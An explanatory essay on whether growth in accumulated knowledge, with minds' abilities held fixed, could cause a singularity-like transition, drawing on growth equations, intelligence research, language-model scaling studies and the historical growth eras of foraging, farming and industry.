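# Knowledge growth and intelligence growth: could accumulated knowledge alone produce a singularity-like transition?

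## What do "knowledge", "intelligence" and "singularity" mean in this question?

A civilisation can become more capable in two ways, by improving how well its minds think or by giving them more knowledge to use. Most writing about a *technological singularity*, a time when change becomes so fast or so deep that ordinary expectations fail, concerns better minds. Machines more intelligent than people would design even more intelligent machines, and human affairs would change beyond recognition. Accumulating knowledge could also cause such a change, even if the minds using it became no more intelligent.

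Human history makes this possibility worth examining, because people 10,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today but did not treat infections, cross oceans in hours or split atoms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, noted in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that human brains produced all the social and technological progress of the last hundred thousand years. Progress has also sped up. Contributors to the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, count more technological revolutions in the last 200 years than in the 20,000 before them. The count is loose because there is no settled definition of a revolution, but few people would dispute the trend. If brains changed little, something else must account for most of the difference, and the obvious candidates are a larger store of knowledge and more people adding to it.

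### Knowledge and intelligence

The *knowledge stock*, written A, is everything that people or machines have discovered and can still use, including recorded findings, methods, practised skills and the tools that embody them. It is narrower than information, because information can be useless. A recording of radio static may contain as many bits as a tide table, but only the tide table helps a pilot bring a ship into harbour. Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) uses the word "order" for how well information fits a purpose. *Knowledge, Reasoning and Superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies a similar test to AI systems. It defines knowledge as data objects that encode information relevant to a task, such as books, datasets or trained neural networks.

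The stock of knowledge can shrink as well as grow. Libraries burn, and some skills are lost when the last person who practised them dies. *Tacit knowledge*, which people learn by practice and never fully write down, is especially at risk of being lost this way. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) and his co-authors model the collapse of a society's general knowledge and find that better sharing and pooling of what people know makes a society more resilient to it.

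Some writers would restrict "knowledge" further, to what a mind has understood. *You Cannot Offload Understanding*, an essay on a personal website, gives an example from experimental design, where a student can look up a specific confounding factor but not the habit of expecting one. It therefore identifies knowledge with a working model of the world inside the thinker. The broader definition is more convenient for a whole civilisation, because a method in a manual remains usable as long as somebody can learn it. Still, the objection shows how much A depends on living minds to stay usable.

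*Discovery capacity*, written L, is the number, speed and ability of the minds, human or machine, working to discover new things. *General intelligence* is an individual mind's ability to solve unfamiliar problems and learn new skills, as distinct from what it already knows. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence similarly, as how efficiently a system acquires skills, after allowing for its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* mentions this definition as a way to quantify intelligence.

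Other definitions count knowledge as part of intelligence. Muehlhauser (2012) defines intelligence as the capacity for efficient optimisation across many domains, or roughly how far an agent can steer the world towards its preferences with given resources. By this measure, an almanac makes a farmer more intelligent if it helps the farmer get more out of the same field. The LessWrong essay also includes knowledge, as "crystallized" intelligence, alongside the "fluid" intelligence used to think through new problems. These definitions are reasonable for other purposes, but here they would blur the distinction between knowledge growth and intelligence growth, since any growth of the first would also count as growth of the second. Separating knowledge from the capability to learn can also be an engineering goal. Eric Drexler (2015) proposed doing this by shrinking a self-improving AI system to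 the shortest description still capable of open-ended improvement.

### Meanings of "singularity"

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann talked with his colleague Stan Ulam about accelerating technological progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The singularity in Ulam's paraphrase of their conversation does not require a new kind of mind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge noted that von Neumann was apparently still thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intellect.

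The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of a superhuman intellect in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The feedback in his argument depends on each machine being a cleverer designer than its predecessor, though it may well know more too.

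Vinge used "singularity" to mean a limit to prediction. The Kurzweil Library's *What is the Singularity?* (2001) dates his usage to 1982 and traces it to mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which existing models stop being valid. The equations of relativity, for instance, give only infinities inside a black hole. In 1993 Vinge wrote of a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would cause it, and was explicit that nothing less would. Without superhuman minds he expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", and if no machine ever "woke up" he foresaw a golden age that would also be an end of progress. In effect, he answers "no" to whether knowledge alone could suffice, but he does so in a parenthesis and cites the biologist Gunther Stent instead of giving an argument.

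Kurzweil's central claim is that technological change accelerates, growing exponentially because each generation of tools helps people make the next. By his estimate, the rate of progress doubles every decade, and the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. His small mathematical model relates the world's knowledge of how to build computers to the computing power that a given sum of money buys. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power. Knowledge therefore grows exponentially, but not on its own, because the machines that make the discoveries also become more powerful. Kurzweil says that at some point people with unenhanced minds clearly could not keep up with endless acceleration. The later stages he describes rely on scientists a thousand times more intelligent than today's, thinking a thousand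 times faster.

These ideas are less compatible than popular accounts suggest. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay describes a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. This forecast contradicts the strong form of Vinge's claim, that nobody can predict what happens after that arrival, and the strong form of Good's, that smarter machines would push progress far ahead of the old trend.

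In the stricter mathematical sense, a *finite-time singularity* is growth whose equation reaches infinity at a definite date. Kurzweil said in 2001 that he was not forecasting one, and said so again in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He writes there that growth rates will remain finite but will look vertical to the people living through them.

Some of these meanings would settle the question by definition. Knowledge alone cannot produce a singularity if the definition requires superhuman minds, and probably nothing can if it requires infinity. A usable definition must name an observable change and leave its cause open. Thorstad, following earlier authors, says that any singularity hypothesis must specify a quantity and claim that its growth will accelerate, leading to a discontinuity in history. On this pattern, a *singularity-like transition*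 is a lasting rise in the growth rate of a civilisation's capabilities by a factor of ten or more, as happened with farming or industry. A society whose capabilities double every 35 years would, after such a transition, double them every three and a half years or less.

This threshold is lower than the one in the claim Thorstad disputes, that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude. A tenfold rise in growth belongs with the weaker economic claims he sets aside, which he considers highly contentious but worth serious study.

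### Two senses of "knowledge alone"

In the *strict sense*, knowledge alone means that A grows while the number, speed and ability of minds stay fixed. An example would be a scientific community that has the same headcount and talents in every generation, but inherits everything earlier generations found out. In the *wide sense*, only the ability of each mind stays fixed. There may be more minds, as happens when better farming feeds more people, or the minds may be faster, as they might be if they ran on computers.

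Tools and methods count as knowledge in both senses. A microscope, the decimal system and a statistical test all belong to A, even though they let their users do things that no unaided mind could manage. Vinge would object, since he argues under the heading of "intelligence amplification" that every improvement in people's access to information is in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. He guesses that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test. But the workstation improves the performance of the pair and leaves the person's own ability unchanged. Machines that begin to do research themselves are harder to place. A computer that a chemist uses to calculate belongs to A, while one that chooses and pursues its own lines of inquiry counts as a mind for this purpose and belongs to L. Real systems may move from A to L gradually,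 so placing some of them will be a matter of judgement.

Knowledge of how to build a better mind also belongs to A, and it can accumulate under either sense as long as nobody acts on it. Once somebody builds the better mind, ability has changed, and the growth that follows no longer comes from knowledge alone.

The wide sense covers more than it may appear to, because speed alone can be a great advantage. Vinge imagines a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly than he does. Within a few years of his own time, the prisoner would surely give them some "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge calls this "weak superhumanity" and doubts that it adds up to the strong kind, because a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand subjective years might never reach one human insight. The analogy is less decisive for human minds, which can already do science.

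Recent work on AI draws a similar distinction. Several mathematical models of AI progress depend on more efficient software, which lets the same chips run more AI labour. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that these models describe a "labour explosion" and do not model the intelligence explosion itself. If each worker's ability stays the same, a labour explosion counts as "knowledge alone" in the wide sense.

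Growth in the ability of minds is different from growth in knowledge, and *Knowledge, Reasoning and Superintelligence* illustrates the difference with two imaginary AI systems. The first reasons about as well as the best language models of early 2025, or a little better, but knows everything that civilisation would discover in a few hundred more years. The second has an IQ of perhaps 300, if the scale still means anything that high, but knows only what people knew in the year 600. The first could give standard answers to problems that nobody alive can solve. The second would be superb at working through a long and unfamiliar problem, but would lack even the standard answers that schoolchildren now learn. If it could store its conclusions, it would soon start to build up its own knowledge, which is one reason it is hard in practice to find one kind of growth without the other.

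### The growth exponent

Whether accumulation fades, compounds or explodes depends on how existing knowledge affects the search for more. A standard way to write this is

dA/dt = k·A^r

The left side is the amount of knowledge that people add per year. The *growth exponent* r is how strongly existing knowledge helps or hinders them in adding more. The factor k covers everything else that affects the pace, especially discovery capacity. Economists write discovery capacity separately in the idea production function, dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β). If "knowledge alone" is meant strictly, k is constant.

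If r = 0, people add the same amount every year, whatever the size of the stock. If r = 1, doubling the stock doubles the additions, so the stock grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. If r = 2, doubling the stock quadruples the additions. Each case in the table starts at a growth rate of 2% a year, with k held fixed.

| r | Stock doubles (year) | Quadruples (year) | Grows eightfold (year) | Reaches infinity (year) | Growth rate once eightfold |
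|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 150 | 350 | never | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 41 | 100 | 183 | never | 0.7% |
| 1 | 35 | 69 | 104 | never | 2% |
| 1.5 | 29 | 50 | 65 | 100 | 5.7% |
| 2 | 25 | 37.5 | 43.75 | 50 | 16% |

The cases differ little at the first doubling but greatly by the third. At r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last: 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take only 50 years in total. For any r above 1, the time to reach infinity is 1/((r − 1)·g), where g is the starting growth rate, so an exponent only slightly above 1 delays the infinity for a long time but doesn't prevent it. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) concluded that even small increasing returns generally tend to produce radical growth.

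Thorstad illustrates the gap with two examples. A quantity growing exponentially at 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows more than a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. The equation above fits these three figures when r is about 1.8.

The equation also links the exponent r to the definition of a transition, because the stock's growth rate at any moment is k·A^(r−1). With k fixed, this rate falls over time if r is below 1, stays constant if r equals 1 and rises if r is above 1. At r = 2, the growth rate has risen tenfold by year 45, when the stock has grown tenfold. At r = 1.5, the stock must grow a hundredfold to produce the same rise, which takes until year 90. In the strict sense, then, knowledge alone can produce a transition only if r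 stays above 1 for long enough. In the wide sense, more minds or faster minds can also produce one by raising k. At r = 1, a lasting tenfold rise in k is enough for a transition, and if knowledge itself increases the number of minds, the feedback can raise the effective exponent.

Knowledge has no natural unit, so these numbers can depend on the scale chosen. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is logarithmic. Measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same programs have improved exponentially. Some conclusions still hold under some changes of scale. Suppose that capabilities rise as a power p of the stock of knowledge. Their growth rate is then p times that of the stock, so if one growth rate rises tenfold, the other does too. The exponent for capabilities is 1 + (r − 1)/p, which lies on the same side of 1 as r. On a logarithmic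 scale, a quantity that reaches infinity at some date still does so, but proportional changes in its growth rate are not preserved. A claim that growth will become ten times faster therefore assumes a measure more like output or computing speed than like a chess rating.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone working in the field believes growth will actually reach infinity. Every known growth process has run into some limit that the simple equation leaves out. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model in which world population would become infinite by 2026. The model reflected decades of accelerating growth, but demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Knowledge could also be limited by how much there is to discover, or by the materials and energy that discovery requires. The speed of discovery is limited too, because each round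 of experiment and construction takes some minimum time, and growth in discrete steps of that kind cannot reach infinity by any date. Growth may also not follow a power law. If dA/dt equals A·log A, growth eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at all times.

Some measures can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. For example, the average time between a machine's failures becomes infinite when the machine stops failing, though its reliability may only have risen from above 99 per cent to 100. If an equation predicts that a quantity such as knowledge will become infinite on a certain date, that date is better read as the latest by which the equation must have stopped being true. The equation may still have been accurate before then, while capabilities multiplied many times.

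A transition can also happen without r exceeding 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers a case in which AI research follows the same course it would have taken with only human researchers, but ten times as fast. Only k changes in the equation and the curve keeps its shape, but each calendar year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

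## Can intelligence be separated from what is known?

Asking what knowledge can do while intelligence stays fixed assumes that the two can be told apart. This is hard to do for any single task. A doctor who makes a difficult diagnosis reasons from the symptoms but has also seen or read about thousands of earlier cases, and nobody can say how much each contributed. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have drawn the line in different places, so some kinds of growth count as knowledge under one definition and as intelligence under another.

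### Where to draw the line

The psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed the best-known division of intelligence in the 1940s and published an experimental test of it in 1963. *Fluid intelligence* is the ability to think through a new problem, such as finding the shape that completes an unfamiliar pattern. *Crystallized intelligence* is the ability to apply knowledge and skills already acquired, as in a vocabulary test. Fluid scores usually start to fall in early adulthood, while vocabulary often stays steady or grows for decades afterwards. Still, people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the other. Cattell explained this by proposing that people use fluid ability to learn, so a vocabulary score partly reflects how quickly someone learned in the past and what chances they had to do so.

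In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet separates intelligence in machines from skill, which he calls "merely the output of the process of intelligence". A programmer can give a system any amount of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice, so skill alone is little evidence that the system can cope with something new. In simplified form, his measure of learning efficiency divides the skill a system reaches by its prior knowledge plus its experience, with more credit for less familiar tasks. If two people start equal and reach the same standard at a card game, one after ten hands and the other after a thousand, the faster learner is more intelligent at that game. A system that starts with more knowledge scores lower for the same final skill. On this definition, accumulated knowledge and skill can both grow indefinitely while intelligence stays the same.

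Chollet built the ARC-AGI benchmarks to apply the definition. They are sets of abstract puzzles that he meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. This objection applies more to the test than to the definition, but using the definition to classify real cases requires some test.

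Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Knowledge, Reasoning and Superintelligence* (2025) adapts Cattell's terms to computer programs. Crystallized intelligence is how well a system performs with very little thinking, as when a neural network gives its immediate answer. Fluid intelligence is how much its performance improves when it uses all its thinking time. For example, the network in AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, could suggest a good move immediately, and a search through possible continuations then found better ones.

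This measure is practical, but the result depends on what the system has already learned. Suppose a program wins 40% of its games without searching and 95% after a search, so its fluid score is the difference, 55 points. Its programmers then train the network on the moves the search found, and the program now wins 80% without searching and 97% after a search. It plays better both ways, but its fluid score has fallen to 17 points. A child who memorises the multiplication tables would see a similar fall without becoming any worse at thinking. The measure therefore works best on problems whose answers the system has not already stored.

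In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, computer scientist J. Storrs Hall distinguishes the intelligence of individuals from the capability of the scientific community. An individual's IQ is fairly stable through life, and Hall suggests that the average among scientists may even have dropped since Galileo's day because there are so many more of them. The community has nevertheless become far more capable, since each new instrument or method spreads and improves many people's work. Hall argues that talk of runaway self-improvement confuses the two. A self-improving AI would resemble the scientific community running faster, so in effect he expects machines to raise k without changing r.

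### A future library and an ancient genius

Cotton-Barratt calls his two imagined systems conceivable but unrealistic. The ordinary reasoner with a library from the future could look up answers immediately, but putting them to use would take longer. A reader in 1700 with instructions for making a transistor would have needed silicon far purer than anyone could produce, and instruments to check its purity. The library might describe the intermediate steps, but people would still have to carry them out. It would also lack any tacit knowledge that was never written down. The system's ordinary reasoning would matter most in cases that no entry quite fits, such as a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses, and in research that goes beyond what the library covers.

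The library would increase A enormously, but only once. At 2% a year, 300 years of growth multiply the stock about 400 times. If people absorbed it all in 30 years, the stock would grow by 20% a year, ten times the old rate. What happened next would depend on the growth exponent, r. With r = 1, growth would drop back to 2% when the library ran out, so the surge would not count as a singularity-like transition. With r = 1.5 from then on, the larger stock would keep growth at about 40% a year. With r = 0.5, growth would sink to 0.1%. A library from that far ahead would probably also contain designs for better minds, which could let the system escape its own limits.

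The genius limited to the knowledge of 600 AD would do best in mathematics, which requires little besides definitions and time to think. It would have Euclid and Archimedes to build on, and might rediscover in months what took mathematicians a thousand years. It could also invent methods that need no equipment, such as comparing treated patients with untreated ones. Astronomy would be harder, because better thinking reduces the number of observations a discovery requires, but seldom to zero. Johannes Kepler gave up a circular model of the orbit of Mars because it missed Tycho Brahe's observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. Ancient observations often had larger errors, so the genius could have thought of an elliptical orbit but not shown that it was right.

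Much also depends on whether the genius can remember. A version that started afresh in every session, like most language models in 2025, could not build on what it had learned in earlier ones. With memory, the genius would have a higher k. If its knowledge grew by 20% a year while that of a rival with a large library grew by 2%, the genius would make up even a thousandfold disadvantage in about 38 years, as long as experiments did not slow it down.

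A language model somewhat like the ancient system now exists, though it is not exceptionally intelligent. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. They trained it on English text from before 1931, and trained a second model of the same design on modern web text, using the same amount of computation. The two performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. The old-text model did worse on knowledge, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. Errors in scanned books may explain part of the rest. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from conventional machine transcriptions as from human ones.

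They also gave models of both kinds a programming test, with a few example programs to learn from and 100 attempts at each problem. The old-text models did far worse. Their correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to an example, such as turning a plus sign into a minus sign to reverse a cipher, though their scores improved slowly with model size. So a model can match another of the same design but trained on different text at some general skills, and still fall far behind it at a skill that people would normally call reasoning. The separation in time is also imperfect, since the 13-billion-parameter model can reproduce some details of the Second World War and the United Nations.

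### Does a wide range of abilities mean a slow transition?

In *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things like technological artefacts. They argue that human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while techne has improved considerably and varies more from person to person than intelligence does. They infer that if machines overtook human techne, the transition would probably be "prolonged rather than explosive", and that human organisations could therefore keep control of AI.

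This inference seems to mean that machines would pass the least capable people long before the most capable. That requires a separate argument about how fast machines improve, because the variation among people gives only the distance to cross. Suppose the best-equipped experts can do a thousand times as much as people with the least training and equipment, which is about ten doublings. A machine whose techne doubled every 35 years would take about 350 years to cross that range. If it doubled every three months, it would take two and a half years.

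Much of the variation comes from unequal access, because a person needs years to learn a profession and may never get to work in a laboratory. Programs can acquire the written part of an expert's knowledge much faster. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li, a researcher at the company Pine AI, tracks one obscure example, the puzzles in a hacking contest at a Chinese university. Li reports that in May 2024 GPT-4o recognized the contest but gave false puzzle titles, while nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. Li concludes that a handful of models are acquiring the knowledge of whole research communities. They have not acquired all of it, since even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably identify the work of researchers with only 10 to 50 citations.

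A better argument for a slow transition is that techne includes physical equipment. A program that has learned everything about chip factories still has no factory, and people or robots need time to build one. That would be true even if everyone had the same techne, so the argument doesn't depend on differences in techne. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues for a much faster transition, in which AI speeds up research enough to produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Even if Jebari and Lundborg are right about the pace, a slow change can still be a singularity-like transition, as the spread of farming was over thousands of years.

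### How knowledge becomes ability

Some knowledge changes how a mind works, whereas all these divisions treat knowledge as something a mind uses. Notation is a simple example. To multiply 347 by 28, a schoolchild using decimal notation recalls six single-digit products, writes them in the right columns and adds them to get 9,716. Roman numerals (CCCXLVII times XXVIII) have no such columns, so most people would need an abacus or a lot of time. A child who knows decimal notation would therefore seem more intelligent on a timed test than a child with the same brain who doesn't know it.

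Concepts have a similar effect on memory. William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master placed far more pieces correctly than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but lost nearly all of this advantage when the pieces were arranged at random. The master remembered familiar groups of pieces, while the beginner had to remember each piece separately. Anyone who tested only real positions would have concluded that chess masters have better memories in general.

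IQ scores raise the same problem for whole populations. In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn drew attention to large gains in average scores across many countries, now called the *Flynn effect* and usually estimated at about three points a decade over the twentieth century. At that pace, an average person from 1900 would score about 70 by the standards of 2000, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability, which is hard to believe of half the population. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) pooled data from 31 countries and found that scores rose about 4 points a decade on fluid tests and about 2 on crystallized ones, although a simple theory would predict the smallest gains on fluid tests.

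One interpretation is that better nutrition and health produced brains that work better. Flynn emphasised new habits of thought. A person in 1900, asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. A modern schoolchild says that both are mammals, which earns credit on the test because it names an abstract category. Schooling teaches this kind of answer. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in a meta-analysis of studies with more than 600,000 participants, estimated that an extra year of education adds between one and five IQ points. Practice with tests may also have contributed. More recently, scores have fallen in some rich countries, including Norway, where Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found both the rise and the fall among brothers from the same families, which suggests that the causes are environmental rather than genetic.

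If health explains the gains in test scores, the ability of minds rose in the twentieth century, and knowledge alone did not produce that period's growth. If habits of abstraction explain them, the gains belong in A as practised skills, even though the tests counted them as fluid intelligence. Both probably contributed. We cannot tell from rising test scores alone whether A or the ability of minds has grown.

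Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* and deny that intelligence is a single measurable quantity. They define it as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but there are many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible one would give a quite different number. For example, seeing objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, but it is unclear whether it belongs on the same scale as solving verbal puzzles. They also say that fluid and crystallized intelligence cannot be weighed against each other without an arbitrary choice. Without an ordering of minds from less to more intelligent, forecasts of an intelligence explosion cannot treat intelligence as the thing that grows exponentially.

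Psychologists have a partial answer for people: scores on almost all mental tests correlate positively, so one general factor summarises much of the difference between individuals. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that such a correlation holds at best in one species, and that a language model with a high IQ score may still fail at tasks most people find easy. They seem right about machines' scores, but comparisons do not always need a single scale. If one system does better than another at every task anyone cares about, it is more capable however those tasks are weighted. Comparison is hardest when each side is better at some tasks, as with the future library and the ancient genius.

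### Are people already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch would remove most of the distinction between intelligence and knowledge. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. He compares minds to universal computers, which can run any program. Other computers can have more speed and memory than a universal computer, but they cannot compute anything that it could not compute in principle. Similarly, people may differ from each other, or from future machines, in speed, memory and knowledge, and they can add speed and memory with pencils and computers, but no mind could exceed theirs in the way that theirs exceed the minds of dogs. If Deutsch is right, all growth beyond the human level would come from more knowledge and from more or faster minds, and an intelligence explosion would be a case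 of knowledge alone in the wide sense.

Hall reaches a similar view with a different argument. He argues that anyone who expects an incomprehensible machine must believe that people could program a kind of intelligence that no arrangement of people could simulate, however fast they worked. He would call a robot with 100,000 human-equivalent minds, each running 100 times faster than a person, a "hyperhuman intellect", but he thinks it would understand nothing that 100,000 people could not understand given enough centuries. He allows that a mind below some threshold of ability may be unable to take part at all, which would explain why dogs cannot.

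The main reply is that something people can do "in principle", given "enough centuries", can take far too long to be useful in practice. A language model with 13 billion parameters performs roughly 26 billion arithmetic operations for each *token*, or piece of a word, that it writes. A person doing one operation a second without sleep would need more than 800 years to produce one token. That person can simulate the model in Deutsch's sense, but far too slowly to compete with it. Methods can matter as much as speed. Sorting a million names by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good sorting method takes about 20 million. Deutsch could fairly answer that a method is knowledge, which people can learn. But the dispute is over whether human brains can adopt every useful method of thought, and the theory of computation doesn't settle that. Alan Turing proved that universal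 machines exist for a precisely defined kind of computation, but nobody has defined explanation as precisely or proved that people are universal at it.

### Evidence from language models

Researchers can run experiments on language models that nobody could run on people, because they can choose both the size of the model and the text it is trained on. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. With a fixed total of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, they can train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one twice as large on half as much text. If knowledge and reasoning were the same thing, the same balance of model size and text should be best for both.

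Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, found that the best model size for a given amount of computation depends on the skill being tested. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of computation and tested them on 19 datasets. Larger models did better on factual questions, while models trained on more text did better at writing computer code, which the researchers used as a stand-in for reasoning. The training material explained some of the difference, because adding more code to it raised the best model size for coding. So they trained further models in which the share of factual documents ranged from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to 84%. At equal shares, knowledge still needed more parameters than code did. They suspect that facts are harder to compress. Code is an imperfect substitute for reasoning,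 and these models were small even by 2025 standards.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar split from a statistical model of many model families. The best allocation for MATH, a set of competition problems, used more text, while those for the benchmarks HellaSwag and BBH used more parameters. This only partly supports Roberts and colleagues, because BBH consists largely of puzzles that other researchers use to test reasoning.

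To study how factual knowledge changes as methods of building models improve, Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity about facts that can't be worked out by reasoning, such as the founding years of institutions. Across 93 models with known sizes, the number of parameters explained 91% of the variation in scores. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number predicted factual knowledge better than the number in use, as expected if storage space matters more than the amount of processing. By one estimate, the number of parameters needed to match a given level of general capability halves every three and a half months. If factual knowledge followed that trend, scores at a given size should have risen by about 31 percentage points in two years. The measured rise was about 3 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

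The result suggests that reasoning can come to need fewer resources while facts keep taking up the same space. Two features of the test's design weaken this conclusion. Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which biases the test toward a neat relation between knowledge and model size. He also removed questions that a model could answer by calculation, so the test covers the kind of knowledge that is easiest to separate from reasoning. A concept such as natural selection is much harder to separate than a founding year, because it improves reasoning about many other things.

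*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models on 24 benchmarks, sorted by whether most of the questions required recall or reasoning. Knowledge scores rose more reliably with model size than reasoning scores. Asking the models to work step by step raised reasoning scores in 14 of the 16, but knowledge scores in only 9. The researchers also tried to read the right answer from a model's internal activity before it began to write. This worked well for two sets of factual questions and poorly for two sets of reasoning questions, which is roughly what Cotton-Barratt's distinction between an immediate answer and a considered one would predict. Wang and colleagues present the pattern with size as descriptive, because larger models also differ in training and design.

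In the same study, many correct answers on reasoning tests depended on recognition. When the researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the above", accuracy dropped sharply, and working step by step only partly prevented this. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two collections of documents with identical connections between facts. One described the real world, and the other described an invented world in which memorised facts were useless. Models did better on the real-world version, even though the reasoning was equally difficult. Access to the documents narrowed the gap but did not close it.

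Familiar names can greatly affect how well a model does on a reasoning test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to identify which of two candidate theories reinterpreted an existing one. The five cases included Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's ether. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials when the cases kept their names and in 48% when neutral labels replaced them, where guessing would give 50%. Even with neutral labels, it recognised relativity every time, from the form of one equation. Memory of history is probably not the whole explanation for the drop, because the model also scored 83% on two invented cases with their names and 25% without them. Ordinary words carry information about how things work, so removing them also removes information that a reasoner could legitimately use.

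Recalling knowledge can also depend on reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that models answer simple factual questions correctly more often when they reason first, even though such questions need no chain of logic. Most of the benefit came from recalling related facts, which made the right answer easier to find, much as a person may remember a name by thinking of where they heard it. A model can therefore store a fact but fail to recall it until it reasons for longer, so scores on tests of knowledge partly depend on reasoning.

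In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found that a fact a language model learned to use in one kind of task often failed to appear in another, and that different sets of parameters supported the same fact in different tasks. Which facts a model can use thus depends partly on the task. Since A counts only knowledge that remains usable, adding a fact to A may require teaching the model that fact separately for each use.

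## Did past leaps in human power come from knowledge rather than smarter brains?

The two completed transitions that historians can examine are farming and industry, and each made human capabilities grow far more than ten times faster. If brains stayed much the same throughout, the cause must be what people knew, how many people there were, or both.

### Growth under foraging, farming and industry

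In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled two million years of world output as a series of eras, each with a steady doubling time. In his preferred version, output doubled about every 224,000 years under foraging, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. A simpler version gives 230,000 years for foraging, 860 for farming and 15 for industry, but it also includes an era between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, that is hard to interpret. Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) rounds the figures to 250,000, 900 and 15 years.

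In the preferred model, industrial growth eventually settles at a doubling time of 6.3 years, but actual growth has not come near that pace. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy puts world output in 2019 at $74 trillion, twice the 2000 level, so the latest doubling took 19 years. With a doubling time of 15 to 19 years, the industrial economy grows some 50 to 60 times faster than the farming economy did, which in turn grew about 250 times faster than the foraging economy.

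The foraging figure rests on very little data. Nobody recorded output, so Hanson used estimates inferred from population, on the assumption that most people lived near subsistence. He had only two population figures for the whole period before 10,000 BC, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. Growth from 10,000 people to the 4 million alive just before farming is between eight and nine doublings, or one every 230,000 years. If the first figure were ten times too low, the average doubling time would be about 375,000 years, still hundreds of times longer than under farming.

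However, we cannot tell from two data points whether growth was steady, and the forager population may have risen and crashed many times with the climate. Still, it cannot have grown fast for most of the period. At 0.1% a year, slightly more than the farming rate, one person would have four million descendants after about 15,000 years.

### Did brains improve?

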